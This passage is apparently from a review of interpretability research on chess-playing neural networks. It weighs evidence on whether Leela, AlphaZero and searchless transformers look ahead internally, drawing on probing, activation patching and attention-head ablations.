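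In a related test, Stockfish had more time to score each training move. This did not improve the puzzle accuracy of a 9-million-parameter network, which was 84.0% with 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% with 500. The network's capacity seems to have been the limit, or else the extra time changed too few of Stockfish's scores to matter.

### The case against memorization

Ruoss and colleagues argue that the networks can't be playing from memory. Chess has so many possible positions that almost every new game soon reaches some outside the training data. In their ordinary test set, 14.7% of positions also occurred in the training data, mostly from the opening. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions did, so even perfect recall of them would explain almost none of the 95.4% of puzzles that the largest network solved.

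The training runs support the same conclusion. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more they did not overfit, and larger networks did better on both training and new positions. A network trained on positions at their natural frequency, with common openings repeated many times, solved 49.9% of puzzles, while one that saw each distinct position equally often solved 83.3%.

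These tests are convincing evidence that the networks do not store whole positions, but much weaker evidence about whether they store patterns. The pattern for the knight sacrifice on g6 fits many positions that no one has played before, so a network with a large enough collection of such patterns would pass all of these tests.

Ruoss and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that their work supports viewing large transformers as "a powerful technique for general algorithm approximation", and not merely as statistical pattern recognisers. But they measured how well the network's answers agree with Stockfish's, and a network could match those answers using a different method. Even at a hundredth of the speed it reached against AlphaZero, Stockfish would examine 35,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, far more than a network with 16 layers could work through one by one. If the network does search,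 it must use a much more efficient method than the program it imitates.

Some evidence also suggests that these networks depend on familiar positions. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests another searchless transformer on unusual positions.

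### Strength as evidence about internal search

The ratings do limit how much search a network could be doing in a single pass. T82 gained 566 Elo when it chose moves using 400 simulations of MCTS. With a gap that large, T82 without search would score about 4% against T82 with search. Its single pass therefore falls far short of a 400-simulation search.

But the gap doesn't show that the network looks ahead little or not at all. A stronger network also makes the search around it stronger. When the Leela developers replaced a convolutional network with Leela-CF in their full engine, the engine gained over 100 Elo at each of three time controls. An external search could therefore keep adding strength to a network that already looks ahead, because it would explore further from better estimates.

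A single rating also combines several skills. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of their network directly on solutions to puzzles, which test tactics, the part of chess where looking ahead should matter most. Its accuracy on 100,000 new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest ones from 60.0% to 68.0%, yet its rating fell by 258 Elo. They attribute the drop to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection rather than the network's own games. Gains in Elo may also come from something other than calculation. For the Leela transformers, much of the improvement came from better ways of relating distant squares.

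A single pass through the network can sometimes judge a position better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela, with a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. The 243-million-parameter network gave the only move that holds the draw a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns, but the game ended in a draw. A fortress is hard to find by calculation because nothing happens for a very long time. The researchers picked this example to show the network's strengths, but it does show that excellent judgement can come from recognising a kind of position.

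In forced mates, by contrast, the outcome depends on exact moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela-CF network on mates of different lengths and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Mate in | Length of the line, counting both sides' moves | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% |
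| 5 | 9 | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because it has more moves to get right and partly because the first move is harder to find. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as those in the mate-in-four set, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time, which is its success rate on mates in five divided by its rate on mates in four (58.0 / 77.2). The same estimate gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two.

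A network that looks ahead would show this decline if its layers limited its number of steps. A network that relies on stored patterns would show it too, because long mates are more varied and each variety appears less often in training.

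## What does probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts establish?

Researchers can try to settle questions that playing strength leaves open by looking inside the networks. In an early study of this kind, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to read human chess concepts such as material, king safety and threats from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero had learned from self-play alone, so nothing in its training pushed it towards human ideas. The team, mostly from DeepMind and Google, included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) later published a revised journal version under the same title.

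### How the probes work

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, with 20 blocks that each update an 8 × 8 grid with 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. Information moves only between nearby squares in each block, so findings about which block holds which concept don't directly apply to the newer Leela networks, which are transformers.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for "has both bishops", for instance, returns 1 or 0. The researchers took many concepts from Stockfish 8's scoring formula, including material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats and the total score. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for specific features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

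They then drew 100,000 games from ChessBase, a database of human games, and removed repeated positions. Most probes trained on about 100,000 positions, and all were tested on positions they had not seen. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every block, and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Each probe is a linear formula,

g(z) = w · z + b,

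where z stands for the block's activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the result into a probability. The weights w and the constant b minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where c is the true value of the concept and the sum runs over the N training positions. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to read the concept from a small part of the block. That makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept for itself.

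For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. An r² of 0.75 means the probe's total squared error is a quarter of the error from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that coin-flipping scores 0.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" compares the probe scores with three baselines. A probe on the raw input shows which concepts, such as the number of pieces on the board, are readable before the network does anything. A probe on the untrained network controls for the effect of spreading the input over many more numbers, which even random weights do and which could make a concept easier to find. Probes for random targets scored zero everywhere, so the method does not find concepts in noise.

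The board already determines the value of every concept, so a network can't add information about a position, but it can make that information easier to extract. When a probe's score rises from one block to the next, the network has computed the concept, or something close to it, in a form from which a simple formula can recover its value.

### What became readable, and when

The probes recovered many concepts, though seldom perfectly.

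| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps onward |
| Own king in check; opponent's queen open to capture | Score rises over the early blocks |
| Opponent could give checkmate in one move | Score rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's scores for threats and imbalance | In well-trained networks, score peaks at an early block and then falls |
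| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low score even at its peak |

For many concepts, the probe's score stayed low until about training step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores usually rose with depth and levelled off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks select a move or compute features missing from their list of concepts. Where a score falls in later blocks, the network may have used the concept and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

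The network's moves changed at around the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible opening moves. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability of four standard replies to the advance of White's king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value network's output from the concepts alone. Material began to help the prediction at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. The weights for individual pieces settled close to the values beginners learn.

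Kramnik's judgement fits this order. Before he saw any of the other results, he read samples of 100 games between successive checkpoints. He thought the step-32,000 version beat the step-16,000 version because it judged material better, and that the step-64,000 version had a better understanding of king safety.

The concepts and the better moves seem to have come from the same period of learning, but this doesn't show that the concepts produced the moves. In a second training run, concepts developed much as they had in the first, yet networks from different runs did not all settle on the same openings. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave a different reply more than 85%. Opening theory rates the two replies about equal. Having similar readable concepts did not determine which reply a network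 preferred.

### Signs of looking one move ahead

The concept closest to look-ahead is the opponent's threat of checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues conclude from probing for it that training put "at least a single-move lookahead" into the network, so that the outside search does not have to find such threats. The network does seem to compute something about the opponent's next move. But a mate threat can also be recognised from a pattern in the present position, such as a king with no free square and a queen that can move next to it, protected by another piece. A network could detect this pattern without representing the position after the queen moves.

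"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports a further sign in the mistakes of the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10. The largest 0.05% of its errors came from about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Many of these positions seem to come from the middle of a queen exchange.

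Stockfish's scoring formula need not account for a capture that is about to happen, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. The probe learned to predict Stockfish's score, but the activations it read apparently also reflected the coming capture. This was the first concept and block the researchers examined in this way, so they did not pick it from many attempts. The analysis makes clever use of the probe's errors, but it again concerns a single move that is already possible on the board.

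The researchers also split each block's activations into 36 recurring components without using any human concepts. Some matched the squares that each side's pieces could reach. One, in the third block, appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The component for diagonal moves covered at most three squares in the first block, and longer moves appeared only later, which clearly reflects the network's convolutional design. The researchers could not explain most of the components in the later blocks, and they say that their interpretations of the others still need to be tested by intervention.

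AlphaZero's network represents the moves available to both sides. A search would need this information, but so would any good evaluation of a position, since mobility and threats depend on it.

### A readable concept need not be used

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the usual caveat that a network may not use what a probe can detect, and also that the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the two will usually occur together there as well.

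Changing the position to separate such concepts often fails because the rules of chess tie them together. Suppose a queen is pinned, so that moving it would expose its king to check. An experimenter might move the queen to make a similar position in which the opponent can't capture it, but then the king is in check. They could instead change the activations directly, but the network may then behave strangely because such activations did not occur in training.

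Low scores are hard to interpret too. Part of the network might mark an enemy queen on whatever square it can be captured. A probe limited to a few activations would learn only the squares where this happens most often, although the network has the information for all of them. The low scores for pawn features may partly reflect this, since pawns are spread over many squares. There is also no particular r² above which a concept counts as present.

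The AlphaZero study did not test whether changing the network's representation of a concept would change its move. Spies and colleagues ran this kind of test on a maze-solving network. They altered its internal map and saw its route change.

### Testing play as well as activations

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to narrow this gap in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, they probed an AlphaZero-style agent trained on a 9 × 9 board and tested whether it could use each concept to win.

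The researchers' simplest concept is the bridge, which is two stones of the same colour with two empty cells between them that each touch both stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other to connect the stones. The researchers generated 2,500 boards for the probes for each of nine concepts. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They subtracted the control's accuracy from the probe's.

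The playing tests used 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the agent loses unless it answers in the other cell. By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. But it still wasted moves in 25% of the tests for dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

The agent began passing the tests in play about halfway through training, before probe accuracy first improved. It passed them with MCTS before its policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the individual concepts and the network then absorbed them as it learned to copy the search's choices, as described earlier for AlphaZero's training.

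The researchers also found that the depth at which probes could best detect a concept depended on its context. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when it could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later. The researchers suggest that an immediate win may need more layers because it takes more of the board into account, or that it may feed directly into the choice of move, but they tested neither explanation.

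Combining the methods gives better evidence that the agent uses a concept than probes alone do. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the agent mishandles a concept on the same boards where the probe fails to find it. In every winning test, the agent must stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so an agent with that one general habit might pass many of the tests without a separate grasp of bridges and the other patterns.

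The bridge is also a good example of a multi-move pattern. A player who recognises it knows how to answer an attack before it happens, and a network that recognises it gets the benefit of looking ahead without simulating either move. Finding the bridge in a network's activations therefore does not show that the network works out the attack and the reply.

### Concepts built from lines of play

Probing for human concepts can only find concepts that people have already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack, including some that explain a whole sequence of moves. Looking for concepts that span several moves is closer to studying planning than probing for material is.

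They began with AlphaZero's search tree. For a given position, they took the line that the search preferred and a worse line from the same tree. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two, by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations for the positions t moves into the good and the bad line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the direction simple. If v measured how active a side's pieces are, for example, the inequality would require them to be at least as active at each step of the good line as at the same step of the bad one. When the good line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, and they added bad lines that branch off later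 in the good one, to reduce the chance that v captures several ideas at once.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate directions passed two filters. The teachability filter kept a concept only if positions that illustrate it helped another AI agent, which did not have the concept, to improve on similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than activations from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

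One surviving concept involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue attacking the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

The researchers then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each player solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves for positions with the same concepts, and then solved more puzzles. The 2023 preprint reports the share of answers that matched AlphaZero's.

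| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, by about 22 percentage points on average, but there were few players and puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the fourth player gained one puzzle. Each player's later score is compared only with his own earlier one, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero prefers. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), cautiously reports that the results "suggest an improvement".

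The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's activations group positions by ideas that strong players can recognise but did not already apply. It is much weaker evidence of planning inside the network. Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, and they take these sequences from MCTS. The search program chose the moves that led to the later positions, and the network processed each position in a separate forward pass. The direction v captures what the positions along a good line have in common, but it doesn't show that the network represented the later positions when it ran on the first one.

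The method suits its purpose of studying the network and the search together. To find planning inside the network, a researcher would need to find the later moves of the line in the activations for the position where the line begins. Even if strengthening v changed the network's preferred move, the network might only be favouring active pieces more, without having worked out any further moves.

### Evaluation and search are separate jobs

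In a traditional chess engine, the scoring formula evaluates one position at a time, while the search follows moves to later positions and compares their scores. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish's scoring formula, so their results mainly show that AlphaZero's network learned something like that formula. None of their concepts corresponds to what the search tracks, such as the third move of a line, the position it leads to, or which of two lines has the better outcome.

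A network that plays from patterns alone would need most of these concepts, and so would a network that searches, because it has to evaluate the positions it reaches. The probe results are therefore about equally likely whether or not the network searches. Suppose, for illustration, that probes had a 95% chance of finding such concepts in a pattern-matching network and a 99% chance in a searching one. Someone who started at even odds would then move only to odds of 1.04 to 1 in favour of search.

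Still, the findings support part of the case for internal search. Such search would be hard to believe in if the network had no usable representation of threats or of who stands better, because the search would have nothing to work with. The probes found concepts like these in a network that no one had trained to produce them, and the scores for many of them level off about halfway through. The concepts don't describe what the remaining ten or so blocks do. Those blocks might compare lines of play, or they might turn a finished evaluation into move probabilities, and we can't tell which by probing for human concepts.

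To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need probes for future moves. For the knight sacrifice on g6, a probe would have to predict the rook's arrival on h4 from the network's activations on the position before the sacrifice, and an intervention would have to show that the network's choice of the knight move depends on that information. Jenner and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on Leela.

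## Does Leela's chess network look ahead within one forward pass?

Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence that Leela looks ahead within one forward pass, at least in the difficult tactical puzzles they studied. When Leela solves a puzzle that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6, for example, its activations contain information about the rook move that comes two turns later. Disturbing that information makes the network much less likely to play the knight move.

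The experiments rest on a guess about where to look. Leela scores a move from the final lists at its starting square (s) and its target square (t):

score(s, t) = f(h_s) · g(h_t),

where h_s and h_t are the two lists and f and g are small networks. The researchers guessed that Leela treats later moves in a similar way and keeps information about them on the squares they involve. In the knight puzzle, information about the rook's move from d4 to h4 should then be on one of those two squares.

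### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since even people play many positions by rule of thumb. They wanted positions where rules of thumb fail, and they used a weaker network to find them. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network from the Leela project with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met these conditions:

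- Little Demon 2 gave every move the player has to find a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers set the condition on Leela because they need to know which line to look for, and when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. The condition on the reply makes the 3rd move predictable, because several good replies would lead to different 3rd moves.

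This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has just given up. Nearly all the effects below are stronger in these puzzles than in the others.

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them to improve the results, but the idea of filtering came from early results. In his forum post, Jenner says that the first experiments, on unfiltered puzzles, were noisy and often showed small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as the puzzles the weaker network could solve were removed. He thinks the weaker network had solved those by pattern matching. Removing them for that reason is sensible, but it means the results come from the positions where look-ahead is easiest to see.

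### Changing a position without making it obvious

Activation patching needs a corrupted version of each position. If the corrupted position differs a lot from the original, most activations will differ too, and patching will show little about look-ahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues wanted a small change that ruins the best move for a reason a simple rule would miss.

Leela normally takes the last eight positions of a game as input, so the researchers would have had to invent a history for every position they altered. To avoid this, they trained a copy of the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current position alone, and used that copy throughout.

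For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred legal variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. It kept a variant only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%, while the log-odds that the weaker network, Little Demon 2, gave the same move fell by no more than 0.2. A drop of 0.2 lowers a 5% probability only to about 4%. The program also rejected variants that made the player's position clearly better, because these often offer an even stronger move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining variants, it chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

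The variant of the knight puzzle puts a piece on h6, between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, which blocks the mate. The squares g6 and h4 are unchanged, and the knight move looks much the same as before. A network has to connect h6 with the rook's later move to detect that the sacrifice no longer works.

### The knight puzzle, layer by layer

The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell:

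effect = log-odds(original run) − log-odds(patched run).

In the knight puzzle, three squares matter in turn. In an early layer, patching h6 causes the biggest drop, which must happen because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, patching g6, where the knight lands, causes the biggest drop. This is also unsurprising, because the score of the knight move depends directly on that square.

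In the middle layers, the important square is h4, because Leela's preference for the knight move depends on the activations there. Those activations differ depending on whether h6 is blocked. Since h4 is empty in both versions of the position, the difference must have come from other squares through attention. The obvious link between h4 and h6 is the rook's move to h4.

The same sequence appears in the average over all the puzzles. At layer 10 (the eleventh of 15, since numbering starts at 0), patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04. The largest effect among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves averages 0.55 ± 0.01. A drop of 0.55 would lower a move's probability only from 50% to 37%.

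This comparison is demanding because it sets one square, which the researchers chose in advance, against whichever of 61 others matters most in each puzzle. The chosen square still matters much more on average. If Leela relied only on squares that are important in the current position, such as those around the king, some of the other 61 should often have mattered as much.

The effect varies a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show hardly any effect even after the filtering. The researchers looked through some of these puzzles and found a reasonable explanation for many of them, though Jenner added that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

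The guess about locations was half right. Target squares matter, but the squares that pieces start from do not seem to, and the researchers don't know why. The opponent's move also has no comparable effect, possibly because the 2nd move in these puzzles is usually obvious, or because losing track of the opponent's best reply would not make the 1st move look worse. Jenner mentions in his post that one attention head seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not study it systematically enough to include it in the paper.

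### A head that links the 3rd move to the 1st

Information on h4 can affect the knight move's score only if attention heads carry it to g6 or to the square the knight leaves. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn and found that one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of head L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this weight carries information from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the move Leela must choose now.

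"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether an attention head in layer 12 carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's by setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, which would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage. The head's position also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square takes over after layer 12.

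A single attention weight out of about 1.5 million can make a remarkably large difference, but in most puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5. L12H12 is therefore one route among several, and Jenner and colleagues say that other heads probably carry information back as well.

The head's role also depends on the sacrifices. The result for L12H12 did not hold in the 17% of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may do something different in such positions, and patching it has a much smaller effect. Patching the 3rd move's target square still had an effect, though a weaker one. So Leela still uses information on that square, but most of it must travel by some other route.

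Jenner and colleagues repeated all the interventions using Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of its move. The results were similar, which they expected because the policy and value networks share most of their layers. Zeroing L12H12 lowered the estimated log-odds of winning by 0.49. Another head, L14H3, mattered only for this estimate.

### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

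L12H12 carries the results of some earlier computation. To find where that computation might happen, the researchers looked for heads that work out what a piece would do on its new square. Many of Leela's heads have attention patterns that look like the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square takes information mostly from squares a knight's move away. The researchers inspected the patterns by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly across the layers. They saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and suspect that the network handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

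Suppose the third move puts a rook on h4. If Leela examines what the rook would do there, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares a rook could reach. The researchers blocked this by setting to zero every weight in the rook heads that carries information from h4 to another square. They kept the weights from h4 to d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still represent the move itself and would lose only information about its consequences.

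They ran this test only on puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, because otherwise the line may already be over. This excludes the knight puzzle, which only illustrates the test. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

The two controls show that the damage depends on both the square and the piece that will arrive there, so the network may be working out the consequences of the 3rd move. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12. For a rook move, the ablation removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, more than 1,800 in all, and these heads also serve other functions. A random square is also an easy comparison, because most squares matter little in any one position. The patching experiment used a harder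 test, comparing the chosen square with the most sensitive of the others.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to say what the 3rd move is. They based its design on how L12H12 computes its weights. Given the 1st move's target square t₁, the probe assigns each square y a probability of being the 3rd move's target square, t₃:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c].

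Here h_y and h_t₁ are the lists of 768 numbers at the two squares after a given layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The learned matrices U and V each reduce a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with all 64 squares and is correct if h4 scores highest. Another probe of the same form then starts from the predicted target and predicts the square the piece comes from.

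The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 ± 2% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. In their abstract, the researchers describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but it is accuracy for the target square. Accuracy this high is possible only because the puzzles have one clearly best continuation, which Leela would play.

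The comparison with a random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but the probe could still be relying on simpler knowledge in the trained network. AlphaZero's activations contain the moves available to each side, and if Leela's do too, a probe with access to the 1st move could use them to narrow down the likely 3rd moves. Running the same probe on a trained but weaker network, such as Little Demon 2, would be a fairer comparison. Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, and that accuracy rising with depth is encouraging.

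The probe also gave no way to steer the network. Removing the probe's direction from Leela's activations often hurt performance, but so did other changes of similar size. The team did not show that editing the activations could make Leela choose a different plan. Researchers did show this for the Sokoban agents, which are much smaller networks, so the evidence from Leela is weaker in that respect.

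*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) replicated the results of the three analyses on the same network, using the original code and 23,601 solved puzzles. The probe reached 90% accuracy. The paper also found similar patterns in puzzles where the network finds the solution and then drops it.

The experiments support look-ahead better together than separately, because the probe and the interventions point to the same square and to layers that fit the timing of L12H12. However, the 3rd move's target square would also be important under the main rival explanation, that Leela recognises multi-move patterns.

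### Five and seven moves deep

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines and to different kinds of puzzle. Because Leela's behaviour seemed to depend on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares where successive moves land. Each puzzle gets a label with one digit per move, numbering the squares in the order they are first used. The knight puzzle is 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on a different square.

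The table shows what Cruz found for puzzles that are three moves long.

| Set | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's target square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Opponent captures the piece that moved; player moves elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | Opponent moves elsewhere; player captures there | Weakest | None |
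| 111 | Captures and recaptures on one square | Can't be separated from the 1st move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching L12H12 in set 112 had the largest effect of any single head, a drop of 0.73 in log-odds. In sets 122 and 123, no single head had much effect. Several heads may share the work there, with the others compensating when one is patched, or the network may choose these moves in some other way. These methods can't distinguish the two explanations. The best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead applies mainly to one type of tactic, in which a player gives up a piece and then strikes on another square.

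The attention head L12H12 matters much more in 112 puzzles that end in mate than in those that don't. In some longer puzzles, another head, L12H17, also carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, and it matters more when the line does not end in mate.

For lines of five moves, Cruz found that patching the 5th move's target square usually affects Leela's choice of the 1st move. The effect sizes follow the same ranking as before, now based on moves 3, 4 and 5. The effect is strong in set 11223, where the opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move and the player then moves elsewhere, as in 112. It is moderate in 11234, where moves 3, 4 and 5 all land on different squares, and weak in 11233, where the 5th move captures the piece that has just moved.

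Cruz concludes that Leela handles the 3rd and 5th moves with similar mechanisms. The attention head L12H12 supports this, since in set 11223 it carries information from the 5th move's target square to the target squares of both the 3rd and 1st moves. A mechanism that works at different depths is closer to a general procedure than a separate rule for each depth. But Cruz derived the ranking from these same puzzles and did not test it on new ones. It also has exceptions. Under the ranking, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move in set 12334, but it mostly carries information from the 3rd. In set 12344, the head seems to do something else entirely.

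The 7th move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles with lines of seven moves, under looser conditions because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the 7th move's target square had a small effect in most sets, and the probe for that move did only slightly better than the probe on a random network. Leela therefore processes information up to seven moves ahead only in a weak sense. It is much clearer that the effects decline with distance, as we would expect from a network with a fixed number of layers.

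This limit is puzzling because such networks solve long mates well. Leela-CF, a newer and larger network, solves 77% of mates in four, which are seven moves long, counting both sides. Perhaps newer networks represent more distant moves than the version Cruz studied. Or perhaps a network can find the first move of a long mate without representing the last one, by looking a few moves ahead and recognising that the resulting position is winning.

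Cruz also found that probes could read the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the target squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. In set 12345, the probe was less accurate on the opponent's 4th move than on the player's own 5th move. Leela evidently encodes some information about the opponent's replies, but nobody has shown how it uses that information. This leaves a gap in the case for look-ahead, because the value of a chess plan depends on the opponent's reply.

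### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues did not test for search, but Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play. He told Filan about an informal test on a few positions the team set up by hand, each with two ways to start a mating attack. When they intervened on one move, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. Intervening on both lowered its evaluation by more than the two separate effects combined.

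A search would behave this way because it gives a position the value of its best continuation. If two winning moves have values v₁ and v₂, the position has value max(v₁, v₂), and it loses that value only if both moves fail. The team did not publish this test. They never turned it into a systematic experiment because it is hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

Cruz made a larger attempt, with positions in which Leela hesitates between two first moves. The conditions were strict:

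- Leela gave each of the two moves a probability of at least 30%, and one of them was the puzzle's solution.
- After either first move, Leela gave the expected 2nd move at least 70%, and then the expected 3rd move at least 70%.
- The solution was exactly three moves long and did not end in checkmate.
- The two first moves and the two third moves landed on four different squares.
- The corrupted version of the position had to work for both lines.

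Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met the conditions. Patching the target square of either line's first move made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. This is weak evidence about look-ahead, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1 and anything that makes one candidate less likely makes the others more likely.

The results for the third moves are more informative. Patching the target square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and patching the target square of A's third move often made B's first move more likely. For this to happen, the network must have information on the square each line reaches two turns later, and that information must favour that line's first move. L12H12 usually seems to process the two lines separately, linking each line's third move to its own first move.

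This is the best evidence so far that Leela does something like a search, over two lines and three moves deep. But the effects are smaller than for single lines and vary with the puzzle set, and the sets that Cruz reports in detail contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz also notes that in at least half of the 609 positions, Leela gave the two first moves noticeably different probabilities, although the design called for near-equal ones.

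Cruz describes the two moves as roughly equal, but a Lichess puzzle has only one winning first move, so in these positions Leela does not clearly prefer the right move to a worse one. If it compares the two lines, the comparison is still unresolved at the last layer. The network may not need a special step to compare them. Each line could add to the score of its own first move, and converting the scores into probabilities would then weigh the moves against each other. Whether that counts as comparing lines depends on how strict the definition of search is. Under the definition used here, it would be a minimal case.

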